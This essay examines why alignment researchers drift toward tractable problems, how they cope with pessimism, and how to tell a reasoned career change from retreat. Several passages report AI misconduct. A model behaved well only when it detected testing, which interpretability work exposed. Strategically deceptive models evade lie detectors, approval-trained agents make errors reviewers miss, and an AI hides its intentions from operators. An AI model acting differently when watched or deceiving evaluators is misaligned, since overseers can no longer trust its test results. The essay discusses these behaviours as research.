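Wentworth's account of recruitment seems to have been partly wrong. Someone with access to the figures for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, said that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so rounds were undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Another reader asked whether physicists make progress on the core problems or just spend longer on them without getting anywhere. If people with the right background don't get further than Alice did, recruiting them would not stop the move to easier problems.

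Later reviewers of the essay disagreed about its value. One argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that most of the essay expresses one researcher's taste for physics-style work. Another found the description of flinching insightful but doubted that good alignment research has to aim directly at the problem. This reviewer suggested that people with well-developed curiosity might do better by trying to understand AI deeply and letting solutions follow.

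### The case for tractable work

A reader of Wentworth's essay said he had always sympathised with the drunk, who at least has a chance of finding his keys if they are in the light. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the drunk would find his keys 90% of the time if they were under the lamp, but only 5% of the time if they were in the dark park. If he thinks there is a one in five chance that they are under the lamp, searching there succeeds 18% of the time and searching the park 4%. He should search the park only if he thinks the chance that they are under the lamp is below about 5%. A researcher can therefore be right to work on a tractable problem even if she thinks it probably isn't a core one, though this argument doesn't apply if she is sure it isn't.

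In late 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made a detailed case for tractable work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He announced that his team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Each project would instead aim at a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and measure progress with a proxy task on today's models. A good proxy task is one where success would change the researchers' minds about whether they were getting closer to the North Star.

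His team had learned the value of this feedback while spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. The researchers made the features reproduce the original activity more accurately, but they could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from trying to use the features. For instance, they had predicted that a detector built on the features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it generally did not. The team cut back its work on the technique, and Nanda doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence without such tests.

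Partial understanding can also be useful for a system a company is about to release. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at noticing tests and behaved well during them. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with noticing a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The method was simple, and they didn't need to understand the whole model to find out that its good results were misleading.

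In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda said that work on present systems could help with later ones. He argued that if researchers get the early stages right, they can be fairly confident that a system isn't sabotaging them, which might let them be more confident about the next generation. He acknowledged that it might not, but didn't think the situation was completely doomed. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, described the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

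Soares's argument suggests that this theory of change could fail if an AI system changes abruptly, because evidence from the previous generation may not carry over. Nanda thinks that if timelines are short, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look a good deal like current ones, but he admits that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write down their intention to lie would score perfectly on some tests but miss a model that deceives strategically.

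Nanda disagrees with Wentworth about which work researchers find comfortable. He thinks too many of them do curiosity-driven basic science because they find it the most appealing, and that interpretability researchers, himself included, are biased toward elegant techniques. Members of his team disagree about how much basic science the field needs, and he accepts that it may produce the largest breakthroughs. Theory can also be comfortable work, as when a researcher spends ten years on beautiful mathematics that she no longer expects to matter.

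The researcher Richard Ngo replied under Nanda's essay that "everyone sure seems to have given up". He meant mainly other parts of the field, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability. He argued that large areas of AI safety no longer even aim for the kind of result that could solve misalignment. In his view, Newton and Darwin could not have written a theory of change for their discoveries, and would have done worse had they considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Ngo thought part of the problem was that researchers who have given up don't feel that they have.

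Another participant objected that some people just believe that many modest measures can greatly reduce the risk, and that nearly all progress happens this way. Someone else agreed, expecting nothing to "solve" alignment but hoping for major reductions in risk. A researcher who never thought survival required a deep theory of intelligence hasn't given up on finding one. Ngo's description better fits someone who once thought survival did require such a theory and now avoids the subject.

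### Whether pessimism causes the drift

The different explanations for easy work predict different histories for a single researcher.

| Explanation | What changes first | What might bring her to harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Despair | She loses hope that work on a core problem could succeed | A credible new approach |
| Selection | Nothing, since she keeps her topic while others leave | Nothing in particular, since she never moved away from them |
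| Incentives | Her need for papers, a grant or a job | Secure funding for slow work |
| Flinching | Her attention, before she has a reason | A place to start |
| Honest disagreement | Her view of which problems are core, if it changes at all | Evidence that she was wrong about that |

Selection can shift a field toward easier problems even if none of its researchers despair. Bob can be cheerful about his work and the future, and someone who followed him for ten years would see no change in the kind of problems he chose. The shift is visible only when someone counts what the whole field works on.

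A researcher who chooses easier problems because of incentives may still be hopeful, and may believe all along that other problems matter more. One junior researcher commented on Wentworth's essay that they had stopped chasing papers and become much happier, and that they would have stopped sooner if not for short-term grants that demand visible progress. If a researcher got five years of secure funding and still avoided the harder problem, incentives would be a less convincing explanation.

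Nanda's statements are consistent with honest disagreement. His profile on the MATS website says that since mid-2024 he has become more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability and more optimistic about pragmatic approaches. This pessimism is about a method and is compatible with any p(doom). He also published his reasons, including the results that changed his team's mind, so others can judge whether later results should change it back. One commenter, who had been sceptical of interpretability for years, thanked him because "most people pivot quietly".

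The critics of the drift toward easier problems are often more pessimistic than the people they criticise, which suggests that despair isn't the main cause. In 2022 Soares rejected a proposal by Evan Hubinger, as he understood it, and in 2026 Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade was much lower than Soares's. Two people can't settle the question, and the estimates came four years after the criticism. But for both Soares and Wentworth, the drift is also a cause of pessimism. Wentworth had hoped that the field would mature and make faster progress, and he lost that hope when he concluded that work on easy problems had come to dominate it. Soares thinks that alignment is only "normally hard" and blames the poor outlook on how few people work on the hard part.

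Despair can lead researchers to easier problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been the main promoter of theoretical research on agents, and when it essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that all such research was doomed. A commenter who admires MIRI wrote that its extreme pessimism also saps motivation and naturally leads people to think that if MIRI is right we are doomed anyway, so we might as well assume it is wrong. Someone who reasons this way moves to work that would matter only if the problem is easier than MIRI believes. Her colleagues may take her for an optimist, although she moved because of pessimism. The commenter was describing other people's thinking, and nobody has measured how many people reason this way.

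The reasoning can be sound, because on the logistic model a nearly hopeless world adds little to the value of her work. Suppose she gives the pessimists a 60% chance of being right, and puts survival at 50% if they are wrong. If the chance of survival in the pessimists' world is 0.1%, that world accounts for less than 1% of the value. But if the chance is 5%, it accounts for about 22%, and she shouldn't ignore it. She also has to keep planning as if the pessimists are wrong separate from believing that they are, or she may stop looking for evidence about which world she is in.

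Short timelines can also lead researchers who haven't despaired to similar work. Another commenter argued that if transformative AI is at most five years away, researchers should stay within current methods, because AI companies won't adopt a completely new approach in time. Someone who moved for this reason should become more willing to try completely new approaches if her timelines lengthen, while a researcher who despaired of the problem itself might not.

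### The streetlight effect in an experiment

Economists have produced streetlighting in a laboratory among people who had nothing to fear. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024), 180 participants played an online game in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. In a typical round, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. The players took turns choosing a mountain, saw what everyone had found, and then chose again. Several players could choose the same mountain and each receive its full value. In some rounds, the experimenters revealed what one mountain held at the start.

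Groups earned about 5% less when the researchers accurately revealed a ruby, a fairly good option, than when they revealed nothing. The share of hidden mountains that groups explored fell by 38.6 percentage points, and in rounds that contained a diamond, their likelihood of finding one fell by 56%. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, and revealing a diamond helped.

The explanation is free-riding. Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example in which the three prizes are worth 0, 6 and 15, with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. An unknown mountain is worth 3.6 on average, so a player who can see a 6 gives up an average of 2.4 if she explores in the first period. Finding a 15 would earn her an extra 9 in the second period, but she has only a 20% chance of finding one, so her average gain is 1.8. She therefore takes the 6 in both periods and earns 12. If no prize is visible, players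 give up nothing by exploring, and five players who spread out have a 67% chance of finding a 15 that they can all use in the second period. Each expects to earn about 14.6 over the two periods. Players earn less when a 6 is visible because each ignores how much her search would help the other four.

Competition weakens the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, revealing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, although groups still explored about 20 percentage points less. When only one player could profit, revealing a ruby made no significant difference.

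The economists found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Among the 3,864 diseases they studied, those for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak early leads. A moderate lead delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. Research on Tangier disease, for example, concentrated on one gene after a 1982 study found a moderate link, and scientists did not identify the true cause until 1999. Because diseases with moderate leads might differ in ways that make them harder to solve, the economists also used the fact that scientists tend to study genes earlier when humans share them with mice, since doing so costs less. They got similar results. Their working paper has not gone through peer review.

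The results show that streetlighting can arise among well-informed people who pursue their own interests, without despair or flinching. They are weaker evidence of how common it is in AI safety. The players knew the value of the ruby and the odds of a diamond, while alignment researchers disagree about both. A ruby was also worth something to the group, whereas an easier research result may earn a researcher a salary but do nothing for humanity if survival depends on solving a core problem. In that case, the loss from pursuing easier results could be far larger than 5%.

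The experiment also suggests a benefit from publishing failures. Revealing a topaz didn't discourage people from exploring, and researchers made more breakthroughs on diseases with only weak early leads. Some of Wentworth's readers wanted researchers to write up failed attempts. If Alice published what she learned about ELK, the next person could start somewhere else instead of spending months repeating her work.

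### When AI systems do the well-specified research

By August 2026, AI systems could do some of the work that gives researchers quick results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one with about half an hour of training on a single chip, and shared their results. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

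For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

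The agents also engaged in streetlighting, usually settling on one approach from the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The study was also limited to failures that existing benchmarks could measure. Anthropic, which announced the results, calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging". The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

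One of Carol's possible reasons for doing easier work was that it would help near-term AI systems, which could then solve the harder problems. The experiment supports this for problems with a reliable score. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that it extends much further. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment depends on many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. Examples include deciding whether a test measures the danger it is meant to, and combining pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. An agent trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, so its work on such tasks could look convincing and still be wrong.

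If agents can improve a benchmark score for a few dollars, a person who spends a year doing the same adds less than before, because someone could soon have gotten the result anyway. The case for tractable work then rests more on helping the agents, for instance by building better tests or checking their results. Chen and colleagues leave choosing or building the benchmarks to people. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and someone who takes it on will often have no score by which to judge her progress.

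## Effort made for its meaning rather than its effect

People who can't measure their progress and expect to fail may struggle to keep working. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky offered them a measure in his post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that it is hard to feel motivated when survival is very unlikely, "since doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested aiming instead to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured in humanity's log odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance from 0.001% to 0.002% counts for about as much as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, because each roughly doubles the odds and so adds about one bit of dignity.

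A speech written for Secular Solstice, a winter gathering for non-religious people, calls the problem "emotional underflow". In computing, underflow happens when a number becomes too small to store and the machine rounds it to zero. People seem to round small hopes to zero in a similar way, and a logarithmic scale keeps the differences between those hopes visible.

### What Yudkowsky meant by dignity

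Yudkowsky measures dignity by how much an effort improves humanity's log odds of survival, so a noble gesture that leaves the odds unchanged earns none. He called it ridiculous to read "dying with dignity" as accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, because that would do nothing for the log odds. He also agreed that humanity would survive if enough people contributed enough dignity, though he told readers not to get their hopes up. The title of his post suggests resignation, nearly the opposite of what he meant. Ladish points out in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that a search for "dying with dignity" first turns up pages about terminally ill patients who end their own lives.

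*Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity in the late 2021* documents that he had used the phrase for months before April Fool's Day. In one of these conversations he said that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He hoped for a "miracle", by which he meant a surprise that proves part of his own model wrong in humanity's favour. His theory of change was very general. He thought that a civilisation behaving more competently would be better placed to exploit such a surprise, even though nobody can prepare for a particular unknown one.

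Yudkowsky's examples are mostly about competence. Suppose developers want to know whether an AI system would plot against them. He considers it undignified to train the system on situations they should have kept back for testing, worse to see bad behaviour in the test and carry on anyway, and worse still to have no separate test because nobody thought of one. All of these mistakes make it harder to catch a deceptive system.

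One of Yudkowsky's examples fits the strategic reading less well. The operators notice that their AI has begun to hide its intentions, so they back off and try to align it. They fail, and if they refuse to go further, somebody else destroys the world. Yudkowsky calls this an unrealistically dignified death, even though everyone still dies. He seems to use "dignified" partly in its ordinary sense, to mean worthy of respect. His April post also considers what would look better on humanity's tombstone, though nobody would be left to read it. Dignity is a strategic measure for Yudkowsky, but some of its emotional appeal comes from the thought of failing well.

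Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, explained in a comment that the post's title was a joke, because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of thinking about one's efforts is an organisational strategy. So was the answer to the last question, in which Yudkowsky agrees that the whole post is an April Fool's joke. Bensinger, who said Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed his comment, took the rest as an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views. He wrote that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share either the pessimism or the framing. Five of them had answered his survey a year earlier, and their estimates of the chance that misaligned AI would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from 66% to 98%. The person he was answering replied that the post was bound to confuse people because it joked about which parts were jokes.

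Another reader found a technical flaw. Suppose a study would reveal whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%, and both answers are equally likely. The average chance is 0.55% both before and after the study, but the average of the two log odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%. Someone maximising her expected dignity, measured in log odds, would therefore count the study as a loss merely because it informed her, and would prefer not to look, even though Yudkowsky recommended the frame as a guard against self-deception.

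Yudkowsky replied that log odds are meant for the short term. A gambler who expects many more bets should risk only a fraction of her money each time, and people whose chances of survival are very low can similarly make improvements that add up. Over the long term, he said, they should care about the probability of survival itself. His reply removes the paradox, but it also reduces dignity to a rule of thumb, and anyone who uses the rule has to notice when it no longer serves the real goal.

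### Ladish's alternative and other reactions

Ladish accepted the aim of raising the log odds but objected to the mindset. He took his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player looks for her "outs", the draws that could still win her the game, and plays as if one of them will come. He considered this strategy identical to Yudkowsky's, but he pictured the card player as careful and engaged, whereas "dying with dignity" made him think of a patient who is peaceful and no longer fighting. He was very confident that the dignity frame was bad for him and much less sure about other people. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

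His readers worried that a hundred people playing to different outs without shared leadership might work at cross-purposes. One pointed out that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh the good the slogan did. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive schemes tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. That is limited comfort, since the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

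The best defence of dignity in that discussion was that it could help researchers choose between plans. A researcher may see a 0% chance of survival under two plans, yet feel that one is worth four units of dignity and the other three. If her sense of dignity reflects differences that her probability estimates miss, using it will help her choose better, but it is unclear whether it does. A moving speech to a company's board may feel more dignified than a week spent repairing a dull test, even when repairing the test would do more good.

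One reader of Yudkowsky's post said it had brought them to tears and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. Another said the attitude amounted to giving up, and expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth living in. But a third wrote that learning that even the experts had no plan had finally persuaded them to work on alignment. A fourth had no ideas that seemed likely to survive Yudkowsky's criticism, and said they were only cultivating their garden. Commenters are not a fair sample of readers, so these replies are not enough to tell whether the post led to more effort or less. Bensinger thought that minds differ, and advised people to try several framings and keep whichever one works.

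Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued against motivation by dignity points in *Emotionally Confronting a Probably-Doomed World*, published the same month. One reason to agree is that a person who wants her children to live already has something to work for. If she works for points instead, she may start to choose whatever earns them. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* (EU stands for expected utility) also offers no substitute goal. It argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard is worth about as much in expectation as saving a planet's whole civilisation. It advises readers to feel the bad news once and then carry on as before, because being upset about a danger is useful only where you can affect it.

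That works for someone who can act on a very small probability, but many people can't. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* defends the new goal for their sake, since they may otherwise lie in bed or spend a large salary on short-term pleasures. It considers three remedies: changing their psychology, which would be ideal but rarely succeeds; changing their beliefs, by persuading themselves that something they do will probably save everyone; and changing their goal, as Yudkowsky proposes. It argues for the third because someone with a slightly wrong goal can still see the world accurately, while a researcher who talks herself into a false belief will start making other mistakes about AI, since beliefs are connected.

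This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing people who adopted the frame with similar people who didn't. One defender said that those who find the mindset harmful won't use it. But the reader who was in tears had already read the post, and people can't always dismiss a thought that hurts them. A climate activist who answered that reader suggested a different remedy, which keeps the goal and changes only the choice of work. The activist said despair had become a major threat to their movement, so members now asked which effective activities they could keep up for another decade. The activist reported that this reduced burnout and that the hope that kept people active did not depend on optimism.

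### Nozick and Hill on expressive acts

An act that cannot change humanity's odds of survival earns no dignity by Yudkowsky's measure. A retired programmer who writes to an AI company's directors every month, expecting nobody to read the letters, therefore earns none. If his letters are worth writing, it must be because of what they express.

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to make room for such reasons in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). An act has *symbolic utility* when it stands for something the person values and takes on some of that value. Someone who turns down one cigarette may be refusing all the cigarettes that this one represents. Nozick proposed that a rational person should weigh three things:

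value of an act = (W₁ × causal value) + (W₂ × evidential value) + (W₃ × symbolic value)

The causal value is the expected value of what the act brings about. The evidential value is how good a sign the act is, whether or not it causes anything. The weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ measure how much each consideration matters to the person. Nozick doubted that symbolic value follows the usual rule of multiplying by probabilities. For example, standing up for humanity can express the same loyalty when the chance of success is one in a thousand as when it is one in two.

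If that is right, pessimism by itself can push people toward symbolic effort. Suppose the programmer could spend his free days either writing letters or telephoning legislators for a campaign. This example uses invented numbers, ignores evidential value, and gives causal and symbolic value equal weight. The letters have a causal value of 0 and a symbolic value of 10. At a 50% chance of survival, the campaign has a causal value of 20 and a symbolic value of 3, so its total is 23 against the letters' 10. If his estimate of the chance falls to 1%, the campaign's causal value falls about 25-fold under the logistic model, to 0.8, and its total falls to 3.8. He then switches to the letters, although his values haven't changed. To keep campaigning, he would have to give causal value nearly nine times as much weight as symbolic value.

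Nozick's formula doesn't settle whether he is right to switch, because the person choosing sets the weights. With a large enough W₃, almost any gesture scores higher than the alternative. The causal 0.8 may also represent people's lives, which most of us would not trade for an eloquent letter.

The moral philosopher Thomas Hill gave a more specific reason for acting without expecting any effect. In "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" (1979), he asked whether people should denounce a grave injustice when they are sure that doing so will change nothing and may harm them. If only results mattered, they should usually keep quiet. But Hill argued that protesters dissociate themselves from the wrongdoers and side with the victims by speaking, and that they can reasonably value this for its own sake. He did not think that this always outweighs the harm, so silence can sometimes be the right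 choice.

Hill's argument fits an employee of an AI company well. If she believes her employer is gambling with everyone's lives, she belongs to the group whose conduct she condemns, and colleagues may take her silence for consent. Coxon's first thought about resigning, that he couldn't be part of this anymore, has the same form. The argument supports symbolic research much less. A scientist doesn't dissociate herself from anyone by publishing papers on a method she thinks hopeless, and if she works for a company she condemns, the papers may even improve its reputation. Hill's argument also depends on there being a wrong to denounce. Someone who thinks the companies are making an honest mistake under pressure has less to dissociate herself from.

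### When expression takes the place of work

Hill's protester knows that her protest won't work, but a researcher may be less clear about whether their own efforts will. Suppose a small institute publishes an annual declaration on the dangers of superintelligence. Preparing it takes two months, the staff are proud of it, and supporters praise their courage. If nobody asks who is supposed to read the declaration and act differently, the institute can go on for years without noticing that it has no plan. Nozick similarly observed that governments may keep anti-drug measures going, despite evidence that they fail, because the measures have come to stand for reducing drug use.

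The loss is easy to miss because it consists of work that people didn't do. Whether expression displaces effective work depends on what the same people would have done instead. The declaration displaced useful work if the staff would otherwise have spent the two months checking a draft law for loopholes, but the world lost little if they would have spent the time resting.

In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza studied what people do after a small show of support. In one experiment, they gave some passers-by a poppy to wear in honour of veterans, gave others a poppy in an envelope, and gave a third group nothing, then asked for a donation. People given the envelope donated the most, while those who wore the poppy donated little more than those who received none. The paper's preferred explanation is that a public gesture satisfies the wish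 to look good, while a private one reminds people of what they value. Donating to veterans is very different from a career in AI safety, but the result suggests that praise for speaking out won't reliably lead to harder work afterwards.

Someone can avoid the problem by being honest about what the act is for. The programmer might say that he writes the letters on Sunday evenings for the sake of his conscience. He can then ask separately whether he wants to do anything on weekdays that could help. If he describes the letters as his contribution to AI safety, he is less likely to ask that question.

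### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that called for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. By September, more than 1,300 had signed. An open letter looks like a typical symbolic act, since the signatories could not order anyone to slow down and most of them presumably went on with their usual work.

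The signatories gave up much less than they would have by resigning. Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic, whereas a signatory could keep her salary, her shares and her projects. She might have worried about her next promotion, particularly if Mowshowitz is right that companies discourage staff from talking about extinction. But a company can't easily single out one employee among a thousand. Because each person risked little, an outsider can learn little from one signature about how strongly that person feels. The number of signatures is better evidence that concern was widespread among the people building these systems, though some may have signed mainly because their friends did.

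Coxon, Hubinger and Marks went further in September by speaking out individually, but it is hard to attribute this to the letter. Coxon's resignation is the more obvious cause of Hubinger's statement, and Coxon's own hopes for agreements on pace were based partly on the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in the same month as the letter. The evidence for the letter's influence would be stronger if an executive cited it when explaining a delay, or if a government named it as the reason for funding one of the tools requested in the letter.

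Regardless of how executives and governments responded, anyone who read the letter learned that more than a thousand people in the industry were willing to put their concern on record. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) why such information can matter. In a group of a hundred employees, one might speak out unprompted, another once one person has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to ninety-nine. All hundred would eventually speak. But if the employee who needed one predecessor needed two instead, nobody would follow the first. The second group would then appear to have only one concerned member, even though its views were almost identical to those of the first.

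In Granovetter's model, expressing an opinion can itself change what other people do, so a signature can be sincere self-expression and still have an effect. The signatory can't know in advance whether hers will influence anyone, and usually it won't, but she can explain how it might. For example, an executive who privately wants to slow down could use a long list of names to persuade the board that staff would accept a delay.

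So the letter could have been symbolic for some signers and strategic for others. Suppose one engineer signed because she thought an executive might use the list in that way. Her deskmate expected nothing to come of it, but signed because he would have been ashamed to leave his name off. Only his signature counts as symbolic effort, since he had no theory of change, though Hill would say he may still have had a good reason to sign. If no board has discussed the list after six months, she has learned that her plan isn't working and can try another, but the result has no bearing on why he signed.

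## How to tell retreat from a reasoned change of priorities

People's reasons matter more when they leave alignment research than when they sign an open letter. Suppose two researchers resign from the same institute in the same week. One has spent three years on experiments that kept failing, has concluded that her method can't work in time, and will help a safety regulator hire engineers. The other has wanted to live by the sea since he was thirty, and has recently come to see the same failed experiments as very convincing evidence that the method can't work in time. Both could give the same farewell talk and sincerely believe it.

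Her move looks like a reasoned change of priorities, because it follows from her beliefs and she would reverse it if they changed. His might be a retreat that he has found an argument for. It might also be reasoned, if the experiments would have persuaded him anyway, but he probably knows no better than his colleagues whether they would have.

### How people come to believe what suits them

Psychologists call the tendency to reach the conclusions we want *motivated reasoning*. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments on it and distinguished two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer, which affects the memories and rules of inference that come to mind. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall her successes more easily than her failures and theorize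 that her personality suits academic life. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

Kunda argues, however, that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade an impartial observer, and that strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. These limits are weaker in AI safety, where well-informed people disagree about how likely catastrophe is and which problems are core. A researcher can find a respectable argument that the work is hopeless if she wants to leave, or that the easy problem is the important one if she wants a quiet life, and the cleverer she is, the sooner she will find it.

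Inferring a motive from a convenient conclusion is risky, even in a laboratory. Critics pointed out in the 1970s that people in experiments on motivated reasoning might have reached flattering conclusions only because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. A researcher whose last six projects failed will likewise expect the seventh to fail, whether or not he wants an easier life. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that a wish to save effort or to keep enjoying a pleasant activity may bias people's reasoning, but they list how to recognise motivated reasoning in a particular judgement as an open question. They also think that people reason this way mostly about matters close to their identity, which applies to researchers who stay as well. Someone who has called herself an alignment researcher for ten years, and whose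 friends all work in the field, has a strong motive to keep believing in it.

A suspect motive makes a researcher's decision to leave weaker evidence that leaving is right, but it doesn't show that leaving is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving would be right for half of the researchers who consider it. Those with no personal stake decide to leave in 80% of the cases where they should and 20% of the cases where they shouldn't, so 80% of their decisions to leave are right. Those who long to leave do so in 95% of the cases where they should and 60% of the cases where they shouldn't, so about 61% of their decisions to leave are right, which is still more than half. If one of them decides to stay despite the wish, the chance that she is right is about 89%. Whatever the real numbers are, someone who discovers a suspect motive still has to examine the argument for leaving.

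### Five marks of a reasoned change

Five questions can help a person examine her own decision, or a friend's. Nobody has tested them on real careers, and each can mislead.

One test is whether the researcher can say what belief would reverse her choice. "I'd come back if someone could predict, before training, when a model will start deceiving its testers" is a better answer than "I'd come back if things looked better", which no particular event would clearly satisfy. It also helps if she knows where she would hear the news, since someone who has stopped reading about alignment is unlikely to learn that she was wrong. The test is misleading when a person names a condition that will never arise, such as every government agreeing on what human values are. It can also count against someone with an excellent reason to leave. If a researcher moves away to nurse her dying father, there may be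 no belief about AI that would bring her back.

One test is whether the researcher's reasons came before her relief at leaving. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. So a memo that a researcher writes for a sceptical colleague before looking at other jobs is better evidence of a reasoned change than the same memo written after she has an offer. But people sometimes recognise sound reasons only after they feel relieved. An engineer whose manager cancels his project may notice his relief and realise that he stopped believing in the project a year ago, for good reasons. Having reasons first doesn't settle the question either, because the researcher may have wanted to leave before she had the reasons or felt the relief.

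A theory of change for the new work is only weak evidence that the move was reasoned. The biologist who moved to DNA screening can describe how a screening company would catch and refuse a dangerous order, but a streetlighter can often write something just as clear, since applying for grants gives people plenty of practice. A researcher who leaves benchmarks for open-ended theory might have no such account and still be right to go, if Ngo is correct that Newton and Darwin could not have written one. Someone who leaves to teach primary school only needs to explain why he thinks teaching is worth doing, not how it prevents a catastrophe.

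A researcher can check whether she applies the same standard to options she likes and options she dislikes. Suppose she drops alignment theory because it has less than a 1% chance of mattering, then starts a podcast without asking what chance the podcast has. She could test herself by adding a job she would hate, such as drafting export rules in a windowless office, and estimating the chance that each of the three would matter. She may still have a good reason to demand more of the unpleasant job. If she would last six years at the podcast and eighteen months in the office, the office work has to do four times as much good per year to equal the podcast. She could also apply one standard consistently and still be retreating, if she chose that standard because her favourite option meets it.

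One test is whether people put the freed effort into something their own values endorse. A researcher who has cared about farm animals since she was a teenager and leaves to work on their welfare passes easily, while one who despises gambling and spends his new free evenings on online poker does not. But people revise their accounts of what they value. After two years on a boat, someone may sincerely remember that sailing was what mattered all along. The test can also be unfair to exhausted people, who may spend their first months watching programmes they don't like, whatever their reason for stopping.

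A dated memo or a record of the jobs a person turned down is better evidence than answers she could make up on the spot. Someone who does well on all five questions may still be making a mistake, because the questions test whether her choice follows from her beliefs and values, not whether her beliefs are true.

### What psychologists have found about giving up goals

Psychologists who study how people let go of goals they can't reach distinguish *goal disengagement*, which is withdrawing both effort and commitment from a goal, from *goal reengagement*, which is finding and pursuing other goals. A researcher who works two days a week but lies awake worrying about alignment has reduced her effort but not her commitment to the goal.

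In their 2003 paper *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues asked 115 American students how easily they stopped trying when they had to give up an important goal, and how readily they took up new ones. The students rated ten statements from 1 to 5, including "I can't let it go" and "I seek other meaningful goals". The two tendencies were not significantly correlated, so how easily a student let go of a goal was little help in predicting whether she would take up another.

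Students who scored higher on letting go of goals or on finding new ones reported less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems, but the links with finding new goals were stronger. A student one standard deviation higher on letting go scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on stress, compared with 0.30 for finding new goals. Purpose in life was linked with finding new goals (0.49) but hardly at all with letting go (0.02). New goals also seemed to help students who could not let go of old ones. Among them, the link between finding new goals and lower stress was 0.61, while among those who let go easily it was 0.10 and not significant.

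Their second study, of 120 adults in Montreal, is closer to the situation of someone who expects a short future. Among the 58 participants aged 55 to 89, those who gave up goals easily but struggled to find new ones had particularly low well-being. The younger adults did not show this pattern. Wrosch and colleagues suggest that young people can tell themselves something will come along, whereas older people see fewer opportunities ahead, and some may be better off with an unattainable goal than with none. A 30-year-old who expects the world to end within ten years may resemble the older group, but nobody has tested that, and the older group was small.

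Reviews of many studies support the distinction but find weaker links. *Goal adjustment capacities and health* (Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath, 2017) combined 33 samples and reported the results as Fisher's Z′, which nearly equals a correlation when the values are small.

| Outcome | Letting go (Z′) | Finding new goals (Z′) |
|---|---|---|
| Better psychological health | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Better physical health | 0.03 | 0.07 |
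| Fewer depressive symptoms, in samples at risk of depression | −0.04 | 0.21 |

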